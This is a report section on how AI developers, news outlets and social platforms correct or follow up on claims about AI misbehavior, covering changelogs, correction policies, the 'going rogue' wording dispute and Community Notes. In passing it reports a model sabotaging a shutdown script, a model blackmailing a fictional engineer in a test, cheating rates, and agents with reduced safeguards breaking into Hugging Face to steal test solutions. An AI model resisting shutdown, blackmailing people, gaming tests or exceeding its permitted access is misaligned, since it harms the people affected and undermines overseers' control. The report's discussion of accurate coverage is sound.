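| TFD: forum post | No | Partly | Yes, at the top | Unclear | Unclear |

The test for dates is the easiest to pass. The fourth test, whether people who saw the original heard about the correction, is the hardest to check because a changelog only records changes to the document. It may also matter most, because someone who has already read a system card has little reason to open it again. A company could reply to its own social media announcement with the correction, which would reach at least some of the same followers.

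Archived versions can be hard to find. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 is still online, but the later version's changelog doesn't link to it. The table's yes and no answers can also make a correction look better than it is. Anthropic's correction of the Opus 4 cheating rate does fairly well there, even though it left a false conclusion on the page.

These corrections appear to be voluntary. Neither METR nor Anthropic cites a law or contract that required them, though one may apply. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the 2025 NeurIPS guides for reviewers and chairs and found no power to force the withdrawal of an accepted conference paper.

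### What corrections cost and who benefits

Detailed changelogs could discourage disclosure. A company that lists 20 errors may look more careless than one that lists none, even if the second has made more and hidden them. If journalists or rivals treat every entry as an embarrassment, developers may publish fewer numbers. Anthropic kept adding changelogs to its cards from July 2025 to July 2026, so this risk did not stop it. But most of the entries were minor, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a correction threatened a product launch.

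Organizations can make later corrections easier by stating their doubts at the start. Kwa (2026) opened a METR note about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers by warning that colleagues disagreed with it, and that Claude had checked the math but no second person had, so an error in the note would surprise few readers. METR did something similar for its time horizon measure in January 2026, when one of the researchers who developed it listed common misunderstandings, such as the idea that it measures how long an AI can work on its own. Such warnings help only if people repeat them along with the result.

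The more serious objection is that a company that sells a model benefits when a frightening result about it turns out to be exaggerated, so it has a reason to look harder for errors of that kind. The examples here don't show this pattern. Anthropic raised one cheating rate and lowered another, reduced its own test scores slightly, and toned down a claim about an attack. Its incentives are also mixed, because a report of a powerful AI attack can advertise the model's abilities as well as its dangers.

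A handful of published corrections can't rule out bias, though, because changelogs don't include errors that nobody looked for. Outside auditors could test for bias by rerunning a random sample of a company's published results. Suppose they find 20 errors, 10 that made the company's models look safer than they were and 10 that made them look more dangerous. If the company had already corrected eight of the errors that made its models look dangerous but only two of those that made them look safe, it is probably checking bad news more carefully than good news.

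## How journalists and platforms correct AI stories

When an AI developer corrects a figure on its website, news articles that printed the old figure keep it unless an editor changes them. The correction rules that news outlets publish mostly cover the outlets' own mistakes. An article that accurately reported what researchers said usually needs no correction, even if other researchers later reach a different conclusion.

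### Corrections, clarifications, updates and follow-ups

Outlets use these words somewhat differently, but the usual distinctions are as follows.

| Response | When editors use it | What readers see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The outlet published a false fact | Fixed text and a labeled note | An article says that Claude blackmailed a real engineer |
| Clarification or editor's note | The facts are right but the article is unclear or misleading | An added explanation | An article about the blackmail test doesn't mention that the engineer was fictional |
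| Update | Something has happened since publication | New text in the same article, sometimes without a note | The Air Force denies that it ran the drone simulation |
| Follow-up story | The new development is news in itself | A separate article | Anthropic explains why Claude blackmailed people in its test |

The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, requires its journalists to label the repair of a factual error as a correction, not a clarification or a minor edit (*Statement of News Values and Principles*, 2024). When AP corrects a mistake from a previous day, it also asks outlets that used the faulty information to publish the correction. This could help with AI stories that spread as copies of one agency report, as the Facebook chatbot story did in India. But outlets don't have to comply, and websites that rewrote the story without subscribing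 to AP may never receive the request.

The New York Times labels a correction even when it fixes the mistake within seconds, according to the Concord Monitor (2025). The paper also regularly edits published articles and leaves a note only if the edit involves an error, according to Saving Journalism's *What Happens When The NYT and The New Yorker Make Mistakes*. If an article gives readers a wrong impression without a clear error, the Times typically adds an editor's note. These notes can take days or even months to appear, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The science news site ScienceAlert promises a timestamped note when an accurate report needs a substantial clarification.

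A reanalysis of an AI experiment usually triggers none of these responses. For example, the sentence "Palisade Research reported that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown" remained true after Google DeepMind's team offered another explanation for the behavior. It had also been clear when it appeared, so it needed neither a correction nor a clarification. An editor could have updated the article, but outlets mostly update stories that are still developing, and this one was about two months old. The remaining option was a follow-up story, which editors commission only if they think the reanalysis is newsworthy.

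Careful attribution makes it more common for a story to go uncorrected when the research it covers turns out to be wrong. AP journalists must attribute anything that people could reasonably dispute. This is good practice, but a sentence that begins "researchers reported" stays true even if the researchers were wrong.

The rules treat corrections that make a claim more alarming the same way. In July 2026 many outlets accurately reported OpenAI's statement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Investigators later described a more worrying motive, but the outlets had made no mistake to correct. A preference for alarming news is more likely to affect editors' decisions about which developments deserve a new story.

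Headlines are easier to fault because they often drop the attribution. Live Science's headline that o3 "refused" to shut down was misleading from the start, since the model usually obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown. An editor could have clarified the headline without waiting for a reanalysis.

### How journalists find out about retractions

Outlets rarely update their old stories, even when a journal retracts the paper they covered. *We do the best we can with the information we have* (Iwaniec-Thompson, Sormanen and Thelwall, 2026) cites an analysis of news articles about COVID-19 papers that journals later retracted. Only 8% of the articles contained an update about the retraction, and the updates rarely explained in plain language how it affected the article's claims. A retracted paper should be easier to follow up than a disputed AI experiment, because a journal has formally withdrawn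 it.

To learn why, Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues interviewed ten journalists in Britain and ten in Finland. None had a systematic way to monitor retractions. They usually heard about one by luck, through social media, colleagues or specialist outlets. A Finnish journalist who mentions hundreds of studies a year said he or she couldn't feasibly keep checking them all. Nobody pays freelancers to check old stories, either. In Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), Iwaniec-Thompson said that reporters may have as little as 15 minutes to verify a story in the first place.

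Half of the 20 journalists described what they do when they learn that a paper they covered has been withdrawn. Some favored publishing a new article explaining what had changed, while others preferred to edit the old one quietly. Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues describe all of them as putting transparency ahead of hiding the error, though quietly editing an article is hardly transparent. A few British journalists feared that a published correction would damage their credibility. Another said journalists see past work as "our best efforts at the time" and not as a library that people rely on.

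Finland's press council has a written rule telling editors to correct an essential factual error as soon as possible, in a way that reaches as much of the public as possible, and to publish a new story if necessary. The Finnish journalists accepted this responsibility. But journalists in both countries said that follow-up stories are rare and that an outlet would normally only add the new information to the original article. Twenty interviews can't show how often either happens, but they suggest that a rule has little effect if nobody has the time or information to apply it.

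The other half of the study examined 73 online stories about 21 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. All the stories appeared after the retractions, so they don't show whether outlets updated earlier ones. Ten did not acknowledge the retraction, and eight of those presented the paper as current research. The other 63 did, but retracted papers often make the news because they were retracted, so this is not evidence that most readers of the original claims were warned.

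Thirteen of the stories expressed distrust in science, and only five treated the retraction as a sign that science was correcting itself. Most of the sources were blogs, so these counts may not apply to newspapers. The counts are still a reason to judge coverage of a correction by its content as well as its reach.

Several journalists wanted software that would alert them to retractions. One had already received an email from a journal platform about a retracted paper they had read while signed in. A similar service for AI claims would be harder to build. Software can check a paper against a list of retractions, but there is no equivalent list for reanalyses of company web pages, and someone would have to decide which critiques were good enough to include. Journalists can assess the critiques themselves, but the work is slow. For *Holding Science to Account*, Fleerackers, Nguyen and colleagues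 (2026) interviewed 21 journalists who had covered problems with research integrity. Their stories often required several interviews and extensive document research, and feasibility sometimes determined whether a story appeared.

### The dispute over "going rogue"

An article's wording can also mislead readers. The AP's Stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, has included a chapter on AI since August 2023, according to Fortune (2023). *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) announced that the Stylebook advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems. The May 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) summarizes the term as a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution.

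On September 23, 2026, after months of stories about the Hugging Face break-in, the AP repeated its advice more bluntly on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected angry replies from people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic objected to a style guide making confident metaphysical claims. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AI systems clearly think, since they can solve famous math problems. The philosopher Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind pointed out that people often use mental language without meaning it literally. These companies may benefit if the public believes their models can think, but that doesn't make the objections wrong.

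In October, the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* applied the AP's advice to coverage of the break-in. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, argued that journalists who borrow AI companies' human terms for AI help hide the companies' responsibility. She compared the agents to a young relative who had worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, which nobody would call escaping containment. The comparison shows how a phrase can make an ordinary act sound more serious than it is. But it also explains the agents' behavior by likening them to a motivated child, which is close to what the AP wants journalists to avoid.

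*Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by the artist Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, argues in more detail that the word "rogue" draws attention away from decisions people made. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI switched off safeguards, gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible, and left them a route to the internet through software that fetched code for them. He also warns that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 independent minds, when they were mostly copies of one model that could all make the same mistake. This caution is useful, but the essay exaggerates in places. OpenAI had switched off only some of its safeguards, and it had monitoring, although staff failed to act on the early warnings.

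This criticism appeared before the fuller reports in August. On July 22, the day after OpenAI's admission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran a story that included experts who thought the company was wrongly blaming the technology.

Avoiding human terms can also make an incident sound less serious than it was. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that describing agents in human terms predicts their behavior better than describing them as programs that repeat patterns. Agents divided into planners and executors, persuaded others to sacrifice themselves for the group, and sometimes argued or refused to take part. Goedecke compares this to chess software, where "it is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "it is multiplying numbers" without implying that the software is conscious.

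Goedecke also denies that describing the agents in human terms excuses OpenAI, since people would still blame a company if a group of its interns had broken into Hugging Face during a company project. The example shows that readers don't have to shift the blame from OpenAI to its agents, but they may do so anyway.

Journalists can avoid understating or exaggerating an incident by reporting what the agents did and who was responsible. "A misconfigured test accessed another company's systems" leaves out the agents' cooperation, while "Rogue AI turns on humans" falsely implies that the agents were hostile. A more accurate sentence is "About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards attacked Hugging Face, although they recognized that this was outside their task."

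Even this sentence contains a mental verb, "recognized". A reporter could replace it with "although their messages described this as outside their task", which is more cautious but longer. A strict ban on words such as "want" would also make it awkward to report the investigators' correction about what the agents were trying to achieve. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, favor avoiding human terms but admit that the alternatives can be clunky and longer. This is a particular disadvantage in headlines.

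Journalists can reject the word "rogue" without playing down an incident. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the term unhelpful and suited to clickbait, but also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment in which human terms affected readers much less than a warning of danger did. This suggests that both sides may overestimate the importance of the wording. Whether an article calls the agents rogue may therefore matter less than whether it makes clear that they attacked a real company.

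The dispute also produced a rare public count of the views a criticism received. On August 29, Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, described the agents as three secret civilizations that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The next day the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading" on X, while accepting that the agents had done bad things. Seth's post had 685,000 views in the copy shown in Marcus (2026), *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, and 1.3 million in a later copy shown in Hurley (2026), *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Neither copy showed the view count for Patel's post, so the two audiences can't be compared. But Seth's post displayed the opening of Patel's, so people who saw the criticism could also see the claim it was about.

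### Notes on social media posts

X's Community Notes work similarly, because readers see the note and the claim together. In the two studies described earlier, notes cut later retweets by almost half but further views by only 13.5%. People also see posts through X's recommendations, so views don't necessarily fall as much as retweets.

The delay matters a great deal. In the study of views, about 59% of the 2.89 million views that an average post would have had without a note came before the note appeared, so the note prevented only about 160,000. If it had been there from the start and had reduced all views by the same 13.5%, it would have prevented about 390,000:

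2,890,000 × 0.135 ≈ 390,000

If the note had appeared early, most people would still have seen the post, but they would have seen the note with it. That may be the main benefit, and a count of prevented views doesn't include it.

Neither study focused on claims of AI misbehavior, and notes may work better for some of these claims than for others. X generally shows a note to everyone only after volunteers who have tended to disagree in the past rate it as helpful. A note saying that the blackmailed engineer was fictional could probably get those ratings, because anyone can check it against Anthropic's report. Volunteers might not agree on a note saying that conflicting instructions explained the shutdown results, because experts still disagree about what the results mean.

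Platforms could also add warnings without waiting for volunteers. *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (Yaqub, Kay and Goldwater, 2023) explored a social media interface that flags science stories based on retracted papers. Like the journalists' alerts, this interface depends on a formal retraction, which most disputed AI claims never receive.

### Comparing the remedies

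News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) found little research on how news outlets correct stories online and stated that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals. "Never" is probably too strong, since OpenAI's admission seems to have reached more people than Hugging Face's first report, though that correction made the story more alarming. Most of the evidence for the remedies below is indirect.

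| Remedy | Best available evidence | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Change the headline at the same address | Headlines affect what people remember, even above accurate articles | No known test of a later change |
| Repost through the same accounts | A retraction by the original source reduced belief far more than a critic's question | Tested for persuasion, not reach |
| Alert readers of the original | A journalist received such an alert from a journal platform | No known test |
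| Schedule a follow-up | Journalists report that they lack the time and the information to return to old stories | No known test |
| Attach a note to the post | Notes reduce later sharing and views | Tested on misleading posts in general |

Changing a headline helps only people who find the article later, and copies elsewhere can keep the old wording, as Slashdot's did after Vice changed its drone headline. The outlet should also add a visible note so that returning readers know why the headline changed. PBS generally puts corrections at the top of an article but allows minor ones at the bottom. British press regulation's principle of "due prominence" says a correction should be as prominent as the original. The American Press Institute describes this principle as a product of the print era. It is hard to apply online, where a story may have spread through a front page, a phone alert and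 other people's posts.

Reposting a corrected story sends it through some of the same channels as the original. Poynter (2016), a US journalism institute, promised to reshare articles with major corrections on every official account that had carried the original, and to delete the mistaken tweet. The AP generally avoids deleting tweets because it doesn't want to rewrite history, according to the Online News Association. Deletion stops people from sharing the error further, but it also removes a place where earlier readers might find the correction. In the experiment with the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the researchers showed people the retraction, but a real repost reaches only the followers who happen to see it.

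An alert sent to readers of the original article deals most directly with the overlap problem, because everyone who receives it has opened the article. Its reach could still be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people read a story, 20% of them were signed in, and 30% of those open the alert:

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60,000

The correction would reach 6% of the original audience. An outlet could test the method cheaply by sending the alert to a random half of its signed-in readers and later asking both halves what they believe about the claim.

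An editor who publishes a story about an alarming AI test could schedule a follow-up, so that finding later evidence doesn't depend on luck. Three months later, a reporter would check whether the researchers, the developer or outside critics had changed the account. For the shutdown tests, the reporter would have found both Palisade's follow-up experiments and the DeepMind team's reanalysis. The reporter would need paid time and would sometimes find nothing new. But because the editor sets the date in advance, the check would happen whether the later evidence was alarming or reassuring.
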